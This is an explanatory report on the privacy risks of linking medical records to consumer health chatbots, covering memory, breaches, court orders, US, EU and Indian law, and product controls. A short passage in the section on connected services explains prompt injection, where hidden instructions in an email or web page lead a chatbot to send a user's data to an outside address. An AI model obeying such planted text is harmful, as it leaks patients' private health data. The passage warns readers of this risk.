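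Memory could still make people easier to identify in a way these tables do not measure, because the researchers scored each entry separately and did not test how easily a stranger could identify someone from the full list. Users with memories had about nine entries each on average, while the typical participant had 75 conversations, so someone who got into an account could read the memories much faster, in about a minute. One entry, whose details the researchers changed to protect the user, combined a person's age, family farm and treatment for severe depression.

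Memory can also make a temporary problem look permanent. In another disguised example, ChatGPT had saved a dry cough and an evening fever as things the user "experiences", with no date. If the user recovered, this private entry would also become inaccurate, and a chatbot that relied on it could make the same errors about time that Gemini made with old records.

These findings apply to an older version of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that learns from many conversations and keeps an up-to-date picture of the user. A first version started in April 2025 and began to reach free users that June, as Willison noted, so the entries in the study may be only part of what ChatGPT had kept. After OpenAI launched a more capable version on 4 June 2026, Manton Reece (2026) wrote about reviewing his own memories. OpenAI says this version revises facts as time passes,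 which might solve the problem of the old cough. But users now see a summary by default instead of individual entries. As far as the Rutgers researchers could tell, the entries are no longer in the data that users can export, so the study would be hard to repeat.

The participants were also unlike most patients. The researchers recruited them through Clickworker, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. About 77% were under 35, two-thirds were men, and only one was 65 or older. All had enough technical skill to export their data. Older people with long medical histories might reveal much more, or might use ChatGPT less. The study covers only what people typed or uploaded, because they donated their data before OpenAI made connecting medical records to ChatGPT generally available.

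### Breaches and stolen accounts

The longer a company keeps health data, the more time hackers have to steal it. In December 2025, a hacker broke into the cloud storage of Lena Health, a Houston company whose AI software helps coordinate patients' care. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Starr Insurance Discloses Ransomware Attack*, the breach affected up to 3,651 patients. The stolen data included names, dates of birth, medical record numbers and recordings of phone calls in which patients discussed their health. The company had not yet installed an available patch for the security flaw. A group that steals data for extortion claimed responsibility.

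Most of the data belonged to patients of one hospital that used Lena Health, so probably many of them had not chosen the software themselves. Of the incidents described here, this is the clearest case of someone stealing patients' health data.

In other cases, a company left data open without any known theft. Madrid-García and Rujas (2026), in *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, examined a public chatbot that answered patients' questions from a small collection of medical documents. Anyone could read its 1,000 most recent conversations without logging in, despite a published assurance that it did not store chat histories. The conversations went back several months and included patients' full questions, but not their names. The developers took the chatbot offline after Madrid-García and Rujas contacted them in April 2026.

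The chatbot itself mostly refused attempts to make it reveal its instructions. The fault was in the website around it, so testing only the chatbot's answers would have missed the problem. Users could not tell that the promise was false.

When people use a well-known model through a lesser-known app, both companies may hold their conversations. Chat & Ask AI, for example, lets users choose between models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a security researcher found that he could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, including questions about suicide. The developer had set up the app's database incorrectly. It fixed the error within hours of his report on 20 January 2026, but it is hard to know whether others had already copied the data, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration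 Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*.

A similar exposure came to light in October 2026 at 302.ai, another AI service. It had left 17.6 million files open, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). No one has confirmed that criminals accessed the files.

None of these reports describes a leak of records that patients had connected to ChatGPT or Claude. But they show that ordinary mistakes, such as an open database or a late security patch, can expose very private conversations. A larger company may have better security, but it also holds data on more people.

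A thief can also take over a single account, for example by tricking the user into entering her password on a fake website or by trying a password leaked from another service. Connecting medical records increases what the thief could find there, from perhaps a few questions about headaches to the combined files of several hospitals. The thief would otherwise have to reach those files through several separate portals.

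### Legal demands for chat logs

Courts can order a company to hand over users' conversations even when those users have no part in the case. *When Chats Become Evidence* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a dispute between OpenAI and the news organisations and other plaintiffs suing it for copyright infringement. The plaintiffs first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the ones that involved the plaintiffs' work, arguing that this would better protect users' privacy.

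A judge rejected that plan in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. A second judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The courts accepted that users had a real interest in privacy, but decided that three safeguards were enough: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions OpenAI keeps, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order limited how the parties could use the material. The second judge also noted that users had given their data to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls the government secretly records.

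The sample almost certainly includes conversations about health. More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Removing names lowers the risk to these users, but a patient may still be recognisable from her age, town and rare diagnosis. The order therefore gave lawyers access to health conversations that users never chose to share with them, though this does not mean that anyone has identified a patient from them.

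Critics also question why OpenAI had so many conversations to hand over. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that data minimisation includes deleting data once a company no longer needs it. A court cannot demand a conversation the company has already deleted, although it can order a company to stop deleting data.

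Police and other government agencies ask for conversations too. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024 lists 13 requests for the content of users' accounts. The report for the second half of 2025 lists 75, and OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of those cases, covering 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic received two such requests in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts.

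These numbers are rising quickly but still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. They do not show how many requests concerned health. In the United States, OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives police the content of conversations (OpenAI, 2025).

Lawyers in private disputes can also seek data. OpenAI (2026) has a process for such requests and says it will notify users first where it legally can. Suppose a woman sues a driver for injuring her back. The driver's insurer might want to know whether she asked ChatGPT about back pain before the accident. If she had connected her records, her conversations might also mention an old psychiatric diagnosis unrelated to the crash.

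### Other connected services

A chatbot that can use other apps can also pass health information to them. If a woman asks it to book a restaurant, it might tell the restaurant that she has coeliac disease, which she would want, or that she cannot drink because of her medicines, which she might not. She authorised the connections to her health records and the booking app, but she never decided that this fact should pass from one to the other. The Rutgers researchers raise a similar concern about Google's Gemini, where health questions could mix with a user's email, calendar and files, though they had no data to test it.

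Attackers can also exploit these links by hiding instructions in an email or web page. If the chatbot follows them when it reads the text, it might, for instance, send the user's data to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The more a chatbot can read and the more places it can send data, the more damage such an attack could do.

In 2025, private chatbot conversations appeared in Google's search results. ChatGPT let people share a conversation through a link and choose whether to make it visible to search engines. A notice warned them that the conversation might appear in search results, but Google indexed more than 4,500 shared conversations, some of them highly personal, according to Fortune (2025). Fast Company Middle East's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* reported that people described addiction, physical abuse and serious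 mental illness in some of them. Fortune also found conversations with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in Google's results.

OpenAI removed the option after complaints and called it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). Some users had presumably meant to send the link to a friend or relative and did not understand what the extra option did. They had technically agreed, but the on-screen warning was not enough to make their choice an informed one.

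### Shared phones

The person most likely to see a patient's health conversations may be someone she lives with. If two people share a phone or an account, either can read the other's chats. A chatbot's memory makes this easier by putting the main facts in one place. ChatGPT users can open a summary of the information ChatGPT has about them and ask for more detail on any topic. A husband who picked up his wife's unlocked phone could ask whether she had been pregnant, and ChatGPT would have no obvious way to tell that someone else was asking.

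The Rutgers researchers name shared family devices as a possible hazard but do not report a case of harm. The consequences for a user could be worse than those of a large breach, because a violent or controlling partner would know exactly whose messages they were reading, whereas a hacker with 300 million messages may never read that user's.

A chatbot can also mix up two people's health information. If a mother asks about her son's epilepsy from her own account, the chatbot might save it as her condition. It could then give her the wrong advice about her own medicines, and anyone who later saw the account could wrongly conclude that she has epilepsy.

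## Which laws protect health records given to a chatbot?

Legal protection for a health record depends on where the patient lives and, in the United States, on who holds the copy. Different American laws cover a lab result in a hospital's computer and the same result in ChatGPT. In the European Union, one data protection law covers both copies. India has passed a similar law, but most of its requirements do not take effect until 2027.

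### Whom HIPAA binds

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. Its Privacy Rule limits how organisations use and disclose health information, but applies only to "covered entities" and their "business associates" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Covered entities are health insurers, healthcare providers that bill electronically, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats. A business associate is a company that handles patients' information for a covered entity, such as a firm that hosts a hospital's records.

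A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is usually neither a covered entity nor a business associate under HIPAA. HHS, the US health department, says in its guidance on apps that HIPAA stops protecting a patient's information once such an app has received it at her direction. Suppose a woman in Ohio connects her hospital account to ChatGPT. HIPAA still bars the hospital from selling its copy of her record without her written authorisation, but it doesn't place that limit on OpenAI's copy. If OpenAI suffered a breach, the hospital would have no HIPAA liability for it. The same applies if she downloads a letter and uploads it herself.

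A hospital generally cannot refuse to send a patient's record to an app just because it distrusts the app, even if the app does not encrypt the data it stores. This rule is reasonable because hospitals could otherwise cite privacy to stop patients from moving their own records. But the patient must then judge the company's security herself, and she has little means of doing so.

In November 2026, HHS finalised changes that will speed up these transfers. Providers will have 15 calendar days instead of 30 to meet a patient's request for records, with one possible extension (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The rule also defines a "personal health application" as an app that the consumer directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. HIPAA does not bind these apps, so the new rule makes it easier to move records out of HIPAA's protection without adding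 any protection for them in the app.

The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Providers then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July.

Some patients badly need faster transfers. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients' access through personal health apps* (2026) quotes Kristen Valdes, the chief executive of b.well, who has dealt with more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease. Her company's business is moving records, so it also gains from the rule.

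### Chatbots that work for a hospital

HIPAA applies if a hospital provides the chatbot, for example inside its patient portal. The company that built it is then a business associate, so it must sign a contract with the hospital and may use patients' information only as the contract and the Privacy Rule allow. If the chatbot improperly discloses a record, HHS can hold both the hospital and the company responsible.

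Whether HIPAA covers a health app can depend on how the company supplies it. HHS gives the example of a firm that makes hospital record software and also owns a health app. HIPAA covers what the app does with a patient's data if the firm supplies it on a hospital's behalf, but not if the firm offers it in an app store as a separate business. The two versions could look identical on a phone, so a patient would have to read the terms to find out which one she was using.

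A hospital's chatbot offers patients stronger protection but not necessarily more choice. HIPAA lets providers use records for treatment, payment and running their organisations without asking the patient. A patient can ask the hospital to keep its chatbot away from their psychiatric notes, but the hospital can usually refuse. Patients have more say over copies that leave the hospital, because their right of access lets them request all or part of their record. A patient who wants help with cholesterol could therefore request only those results. However, HIPAA does not require a chatbot's connection screen to offer the same option.

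HIPAA also has a data minimisation rule, the "minimum necessary" standard, which requires organisations to disclose no more than a task needs. The standard does not apply when a patient asks for her own record, so the hospital has no duty to trim the file if she requests all of it.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Once HIPAA no longer covers a record, the main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a broken privacy promise can count as deception. It used this power against BetterHelp, GoodRx and Cerebral. But a company can avoid deception by promising little. If its terms openly allow it to reuse health conversations, the FTC has to show that the practice is unfair, which is harder.

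The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires makers of personal health records outside HIPAA to tell users and the commission about a breach. The FTC's *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) explains that the rule covers an app if it can draw information from several sources, such as the user's own entries and a fitness tracker. It also treats a company's own disclosure of health data without the user's authorisation as a breach, even if no hacker is involved.

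The commissioners admitted at the time that the FTC had never enforced the rule. The agency brought its first case, against GoodRx, in February 2023, and wrote the broader reading into the rule's text in 2024. A chatbot that combines hospital records with what the user types seems to fit the definition of a "personal health record" well. It is less clear whether a general assistant becomes one when someone pastes in one lab report.

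Even where the rule applies, companies give notice only after data has been disclosed. Patients cannot sue under the rule, and it does not require a company to ask separately about each use of their data or to accept part of a record.

### State laws

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, exempts information that HIPAA already covers, so it applies roughly where HIPAA stops. A company must get consent to collect health data unless it needs the data to provide what the consumer asked for. It must get separate consent to share the data for anything beyond providing that service, and a signed authorisation, which expires after a year, to sell it. Agreeing to general terms of use does not count as consent.

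The Act's definition of consumer health data also includes health facts that a company infers from other information, such as a shop's guess from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. Consumers can ask a company to delete their data, and they can sue under the state's consumer protection law. Nevada has a similar law without the right to sue.

OpenAI acknowledges in its health notice that some of the information users provide may be "Consumer Health Data" under both states' laws. Neither law requires a chatbot to offer separate controls for different parts of a record. But a Washington patient who asked only about cholesterol could argue that the company did not need her psychiatric notes and should have obtained consent before collecting them.

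California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act treats a business as a healthcare provider if it offers consumers software designed to maintain their medical information so that they can manage it. A service built around connected records could well meet that description, but a general chatbot that happens to receive a discharge letter might not.

Several states have legislated since the start of 2025:

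- Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025, now in force, which bars their suppliers from selling users' identifiable health information or sharing it with outside companies, with a few exceptions. It applies to chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, so a question to ChatGPT about blood pressure is outside it.
- Virginia has barred businesses since July 2025 from obtaining, disclosing or selling reproductive or sexual health information without consent.
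- New York's legislature passed a broad health privacy bill in January 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December.

More state laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts nearly 100 chatbot bills that state legislators introduced this year, and Diaz's (2026) *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* lists laws on matters such as patient consent and bias. Much of this legislation has little to do with health records. Because protections vary by state, two patients who upload the same letter to the same chatbot can have quite different rights if one lives in Washington State and the other in Ohio.

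### Bills in Congress

A federal law could remove these differences. The leading proposal is the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would set HIPAA-like rules for health data that apps and wearable devices collect. The Senate's health committee sent the bill to the full Senate in August 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*). That is its last reported step, and it would still need to pass both chambers.

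The committee rewrote the bill before approving it. Sahha, a company that sells health-data software, compares the versions in *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*. The new text requires HHS to write regulations on how the minimum necessary standard applies to information that companies use to train or run AI models. This could matter a great deal for chatbots, because it might limit how much of a record a model reads. But the committee removed a requirement that health apps tell users that HIPAA does not protect their data. The warning would have cost companies little, and without it many patients will probably keep assuming that HIPAA covers their chatbot as well as their hospital.

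A narrower proposal from June 2026 would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). It would leave other uses of the data, such as training, to different rules.

### Consent under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it. If a woman in Lyon pastes her hospital discharge letter into ChatGPT, the GDPR applies to OpenAI as well as to the hospital.

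Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. A hospital can usually rely on the exception for medical care, which applies only if someone bound by professional secrecy is responsible for the data. A consumer chatbot normally has no such person, so the company will usually need the patient's explicit consent.

The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole batch, even if only one item is sensitive. In 2024 it decided that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data, because the order can reveal something about the buyer's health. A discharge letter given to a chatbot is clearly health data, and a shopping list may be too if it reveals something about the user's health.

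Valid consent must be explicit, meaning that the patient states her agreement, for example by ticking a box next to a sentence that describes the use. Typing a question about her depression is probably not enough. Consent must also be specific to a stated purpose. "To answer your questions about your test results" would do, but European regulators consider phrases such as "improving users' experience" too vague. The patient must know what she is agreeing to and be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it. She must also give it freely, meaning she has a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it.

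Asking for consent to several things at once can violate the last condition. A company may ask once for several steps that serve the same purpose, such as fetching, storing and analysing lab results to answer her questions. If it has more than one purpose, it should let her choose each separately. The GDPR's preamble presumes that consent is not free if a person cannot consent to different operations individually where that would be appropriate. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example in its guidelines on consent of a shop that asks customers in a single request whether it may email them marketing and share their details with other companies in its group. The consent is invalid because customers cannot accept one and refuse the other.

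Consent can also be invalid when a company makes its service conditional on a use of data that the service does not need. Suppose a "Connect my records" button also signs a patient up for model training. The chatbot can explain her potassium result without training on it, so if she must agree to the training to get the explanation, her consent to the training is probably invalid. In the Meta case, the court held that users must be free to refuse such uses individually without giving up the service altogether. It allowed the company to offer those who refuse an equivalent version without those uses, for an appropriate fee if necessary.

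These rules let patients choose separately which purposes they agree to, but don't require companies to let them choose which parts of a record to share. The GDPR doesn't require a setting for withholding psychiatric notes, for example. It does require data minimisation, so a company would struggle to justify collecting a man's addiction notes to answer a question about cholesterol. But he would have to trust the company to follow the rule, or complain to a regulator afterwards.

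### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, a newer law that came into force in March 2025, sets common rules for electronic health records across the EU. Article 8 lets patients block healthcare providers and professionals from seeing all or part of their data. Providers do not see that a patient has blocked anything, and patients must be warned that the restriction could affect their care. A provider may still get access to protect a patient's vital interests, for instance if she arrives unconscious.

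The patient's rights apply to patient summaries and electronic prescriptions from March 2029, and to medical images, test results and discharge reports from March 2031. Until then, what a patient can hide depends on national rules, and some countries, including Germany, already have record systems with their own restrictions.

Article 8 restricts doctors and hospitals, so it does not apply to a company that offers a chatbot to consumers. If a patient blocks her dermatologist from seeing her psychiatric history, the block has no effect on a copy she sends to ChatGPT. But if a hospital runs a chatbot for its own patients, a restriction on the hospital's access should also apply to the chatbot.

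The regulation could increase the amount of data that reaches chatbots. It gives patients a right to download a free copy of their main records in a standard European format, which is easier for a chatbot to read than a photographed letter. Once a patient uploads the file, the GDPR governs what the chatbot company does with it.

The regulation also has rules for "wellness applications", which might include dedicated health chatbots. If such an app can send data to a patient's official record, the patient must first agree and be able to choose which categories it sends. This is selective sharing from the app to the doctor, rather than from the medical record to the chatbot.

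Another part of the regulation allows approved researchers and companies to use health records without individual consent, including to train AI systems. They must work in a secure environment and may not download identifiable data. Most of these provisions start in March 2029. Patients will have a right to opt out, but if they don't, their records could be used to train a chatbot even if they have never used one.

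### India's data protection law

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is a general law like the GDPR, and it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in India. It has no special category for health data, so the same rules apply to a diagnosis and a delivery address. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it extends only to the data needed for the stated purpose.

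The Act illustrates this with a telemedicine app that asks a woman for permission to use her data to provide medical services and to read her phone's contact list. She agrees to both, but her consent covers only the medical services because they don't require her contacts. This protects people who tap "agree" without reading. A chatbot company could argue that it needs the full record to give good answers, and there is still too little evidence on how much the full record adds to settle the question.

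India's government issued detailed rules in November 2025. The provisions that created the regulator applied at once, and those on consent managers, businesses that help people give and withdraw consent, followed after a year. The main duties, including consent and security, start in May 2027. A company will have to give each user an itemised list of the data it wants and state the purpose. Until then, India relies on rules from 2011 that require written consent for medical records and other sensitive data. The government has said the 2011 rules apply to companies located in India, so they may not bind an American chatbot company.

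### The laws compared

| Law | Does protection follow the record to a consumer chatbot? | Must separate uses get separate consent? | Can the patient withhold part of a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (US) | No, unless the chatbot works for a provider or insurer | Not for treatment, payment or operations; most other uses need written authorisation | Yes, when requesting a copy; a hospital can usually refuse to limit its own use |
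| FTC rules (US) | Partly: they cover deception, unfair practices and many breaches | No general duty | No specific right |
| My Health My Data Act (Washington) | Yes | Yes, for sharing or selling beyond what the service needs | No specific right, but the company needs consent to collect data the service does not need |
| GDPR (EU) | Yes | Yes, when the company relies on consent and the purposes differ | No specific right, but the company may collect only what it needs |
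| European Health Data Space (EU) | No; the GDPR applies instead | No | Yes, from doctors and hospitals, starting in 2029 |
| Data protection act (India) | Yes, from May 2027 | Consent must be specific to each stated purpose | No specific right, but consent covers only necessary data |

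## What control do current health chatbots give their users?

None of these laws requires a chatbot company to let patients share only part of a record, so patients depend on the settings in each product. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot Health and Claude all let users choose whether to connect a record, and users can disconnect it later. But OpenAI and Microsoft don't describe any setting for leaving, say, psychiatric notes out of a hospital record. Anthropic promises users more precise control over what they share, but its launch announcement doesn't explain how that control works.

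The settings and terms can also change after a patient has connected her record. OpenAI changed them three times between July and November 2026.

### What ChatGPT users can choose

ChatGPT's health feature, Health, is available only in the United States. According to OpenAI's help page on 30 November, users can connect supported patient portals, Apple Health (on iPhones), Health Connect (the Android equivalent) and accounts with two health companies, One Medical and Function Health. Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* that the Android version had just come out.

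Users choose which categories of Apple Health and Health Connect data to share. A woman could share her sleep and exercise data but not her weight, and change those choices later in her phone's settings. This control is granular, but it mostly covers the kind of data that phones and watches collect.

OpenAI lets users add or remove a provider of hospital records, but its help page mentions no way to choose types of data, dates or individual documents from that provider's record. In *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the help page for an earlier version, OpenAI warned that the data could include "anything that's in your record" and advised people to connect it only if they were comfortable with that. Some hospitals may allow partial sharing through their own consent screens.

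Choosing by account works if the sensitive information is in a different account from the information the user wants to share. If the man with high cholesterol had his blood tests at one hospital and his alcohol treatment at an unconnected clinic, he could link the hospital and leave out the clinic. Choosing by account doesn't help him if both are in the same hospital file.

After connecting, users can edit a list of their conditions, medicines and family history, for example by adding a missing medicine or marking a condition as no longer current. OpenAI presents this as a way to keep the information accurate, not to hide anything. The edits do not change the hospital's record. If the man marked his alcohol dependence as a past condition, ChatGPT might still read about it in an old discharge letter.

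Uploading a single document still gives patients the most exact control, if they first remove anything on it that they want to keep private.

### Permission for each question

Users also have some control over when ChatGPT reads their connected data. If they choose "Always ask", it needs their permission each time. They could refuse when asking for a recipe and agree when asking about a lab result. But in the prompt that OpenAI showed at the July launch, users chose whether to let ChatGPT use Health once or always. They could not let it read their lab results without also letting it read their clinicians' notes.

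Unless users have changed their settings, new connections start with "Allow low-risk actions", which has replaced "Always ask" as the default. ChatGPT can then use the data without asking whenever it is relevant, although it may still ask before a sensitive action, such as emailing someone a training plan based on the data.

The default comes from the user's general setting for plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to services such as email and calendars. Someone who had chosen "Allow all actions" for her plugins would start with the same permission for her medical records. She can change the setting for Health separately, but only if she knows it exists.

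Temporary chats offer another way to keep records out of a conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, these chats create no new memories, and by default they don't use plugins or existing memories either. Since August, users have been able to personalise a temporary chat by letting ChatGPT use both, but they must choose this before the conversation starts. If they later save the chat, their ordinary memory and training settings apply to it.

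### Memory and deletion in ChatGPT

Users who don't want ChatGPT to save memories from conversations about their records can turn memory off altogether. They can also create a project (a folder for related chats) and choose "project-only memory", which stops memories from passing between the project and other chats.

A ChatGPT project separates memories but not connected records. If the user's permissions allow it, ChatGPT can still use her hospital record in a chat outside the project.

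OpenAI says people should connect only their own records. It recommends a separate account or project for questions about someone else, which would help the mother who asks about her son's epilepsy. But she would have to know about the risk and set this up before asking.

OpenAI began introducing locked chats in October for people who share a phone. A locked chat is hidden from the chat history and search until the user enters a four-digit PIN or unlocks it with the device. Locking a chat does not change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether OpenAI can use it for training.

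When a user disconnects a provider, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has quoted from the record stays in her conversations until she deletes them. She also has to delete any memories that came from those conversations, so removing all the information can take three steps.

### Copilot Health and Claude

Copilot Health keeps health conversations apart from the rest of Copilot. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026), said Microsoft would not use the information to train models. As of June, Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* also said that the general Copilot chatbot does not receive these conversations.

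Microsoft says users can choose which sources to connect, but it doesn't describe a way to share only part of a hospital record. Users can let HealthEx search for their records automatically or look up a provider by name, and they can disconnect any source later.

Copilot Health also keeps a "Health Profile", a short summary of facts the user has asked it to save, such as her age or a history of migraines. She can edit or delete it, or turn off memory so that Copilot Health stores nothing there. When she first uses the service, she can let it review her earlier Copilot conversations, and she chooses which facts to add. This gives her more say over what the chatbot stores than ChatGPT's automatic memories do.

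Microsoft says it reads connected records when needed for a conversation or a personalised "insight" and does not store them in Copilot Health. It stores conversations for 18 months by default. Disconnecting a hospital does not remove what the user has already discussed. A single button deletes her conversations, profile and connections together, and also withdraws her consent to the collection of her health data.

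Anthropic said in January that Claude users "can choose exactly the information they share". They must opt in, and can disconnect a source or edit Claude's permissions at any time. The announcement does not say, however, whether users can choose types of data or dates within a hospital record. Claude already requests records from HealthEx by category, so letting users turn each category on or off seems technically possible.

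Anthropic also said it does not train models on users' health data. It did not define "health data", so it is unclear whether the promise covers a whole conversation about a lab result or only the result that Claude retrieved, two kinds of data that OpenAI now treats differently.

| | ChatGPT (30 November 2026) | Copilot Health (June 2026) | Claude with HealthEx (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
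| Choice of source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of data types | Yes for Apple Health and Health Connect; none described for hospital records | None described | Promised in general terms |
| Choice of dates | None described | None described | None described |
| Permission for each question | Yes, if the user selects "Always ask" | None described | None described |
| Memory | Shared with other chats unless the user changes the settings | Kept apart from general Copilot; optional | Not described |
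| Use for training | Synced data: no. Conversations that use it: depends on the user's setting | No | No use of "health data" |
| Deletion | Synced data within 30 days of disconnecting; conversations when the user deletes them | All health data at any time; otherwise conversations stay for 18 months | Not described |

### Controls in 12 smaller apps

People also use health chatbots from much smaller companies. In *Can I Trust This Chatbot?*, Yener, Chen and colleagues (2025) assessed the privacy controls of 12 such chatbots in the United States. They searched the Apple and Google app stores for phrases such as "AI health" and took the first 20 results for each phrase, 120 in all. They kept 11 health chatbots that were in both stores and had at least 5,000 Google downloads, then added one that another company had built inside ChatGPT. The sample included therapy chatbots such as Wysa and symptom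 checkers such as Ada.

The researchers created test accounts and used each app for at least 20 minutes. They asked common health questions, looked through the settings and read the privacy policy, recording the results on checklists.

| What the app or its privacy policy offered | Share of the 12 apps |
|---|---|
| Showed a privacy policy at sign-up | 50% |
| Let users refuse data sharing at sign-up | 16% |
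| Let users limit or turn off data collection during use | 58% |
| Let users view the health records they had entered | 67% |
| Let users download their health information | 25% |
| Offered extra account security, such as two-step verification | 8% |
| Explained how long the company kept data | 41% |
| Explained what would happen after a data breach | 0% |

The study covered only 12 apps, so each one accounts for about eight percentage points, and the 16% that let users refuse data sharing at sign-up were two apps. Both researchers tested one app to check that they applied the checklists in the same way. Their agreement was reasonable but not close (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They then divided up the remaining apps, so only one person judged each.

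Only one company claimed that its app followed HIPAA, but HIPAA does not cover most consumer apps, so omitting this claim is not necessarily a fault. The lack of information about breaches is more worrying because the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule probably applies to many of these companies.

The study did not test whether users could share part of a medical record. Some of the apps accepted lab results and summaries of doctors' visits, which could reveal details the app never asked for. Yener and colleagues also could not see what the companies did with the data. Even an app with good settings might handle data badly, like the chatbot that stored conversations despite promising not to.

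### How OpenAI's terms changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced the first version on 7 January for a small group of early users. This version was a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own memory. Health could use information from a person's ordinary chats, but those chats had no access to information in Health. OpenAI did not use conversations in Health to train its foundation models. If someone asked a health question elsewhere in ChatGPT, it suggested moving to Health for the extra protection.

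On 23 July, OpenAI began releasing a new version to adults across the United States. ChatGPT could use connected records in any chat, although by default it had to ask first. Memories from conversations that used the records could also carry over to other chats. Early users' old health chats stayed in a separate project, where the previous limits still applied.

OpenAI's reason was that people often raised health questions in the middle of other conversations. For example, someone looking for recipes might want ChatGPT to take a food allergy into account. Among people with access to the first version, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside the separate space, and OpenAI concluded that moving there was an unnecessary step. The figure does not show how many of those conversations needed medical records, or whether some people preferred to keep their records out of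 ordinary chats.

In July, OpenAI also promised not to train its foundation models on conversations that used connected records, "regardless of the model-training setting" the user had chosen. Conversations without connected records followed the user's setting. A woman who connected her whole hospital record could therefore have more protection against its use in training than one who uploaded a single lab report.

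On 14 September, OpenAI changed the default permission for new Health connections to the user's general plugin setting. For people who had never changed that setting, ChatGPT would no longer ask before using their records to answer a question. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of Health users already allowed this. This figure, which is separate from July's figure on where conversations took place, suggests that the new default suits most users, but up to three in ten had not chosen it.

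The September change applied only to new connections. The 30 November help page no longer mentions that limit, but it does not say that OpenAI changed the permissions of people who had connected earlier.

OpenAI changed its policy on training in November. On 3 November, it still said on its help page that it would not train on conversations that used connected records, whatever the user's setting. In the Health Privacy Notice dated 19 November, it says it may use these conversations, and content derived from the records, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. It still excludes the synced records themselves. OpenAI says the training is meant to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant".

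| Date | Where ChatGPT could use connected records | Default permission | Training on conversations that used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Only in the separate Health space | Automatic use within that space, when relevant | No |
| 23 July | Any chat | Ask first | No, whatever the user's setting |
| 14 September | Any chat | For new connections, the user's general plugin setting, normally without asking | No, whatever the user's setting |
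| 19 November | Any chat | General plugin setting | Depends on the user's setting |

OpenAI explained the July change in a public announcement and added a link to it on the January page. It announced the September change in its release notes. It is unclear how OpenAI told existing users about the November change, or whether it contacted them directly. In the privacy notice, OpenAI says only that it "may" send an email or notification about material changes.

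### Consent when the terms change later

Suppose a woman connected her hospital record in August. She read that OpenAI would never train its models on conversations that used the record, so she had no reason to check her training setting to protect them. Since 19 November, that setting has controlled whether OpenAI may train on those conversations. She could have made an informed choice in August and still not know what she is allowing now.

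The exclusion for synced records protects her less than it may seem to. If she asks about her potassium, ChatGPT's reply may repeat the result, her diagnosis and her medicines. OpenAI cannot train on the record it retrieved from the hospital, but it may be able to train on a conversation containing the same facts. The terms permit this but do not show that OpenAI has trained on any particular person's health conversation.

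The notice also does not say whether the new rule covers conversations from before 19 November. This could matter to the FTC as well as to users, because training on the August conversations would be harder to reconcile with the August promise than training on new ones.

Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, had warned of this problem in January. EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) quotes her as saying that only OpenAI's own promises bind ChatGPT and that its terms could change at any time. That somewhat understates the role of the FTC and state laws, but she was right that the promises users saw at launch might not last.

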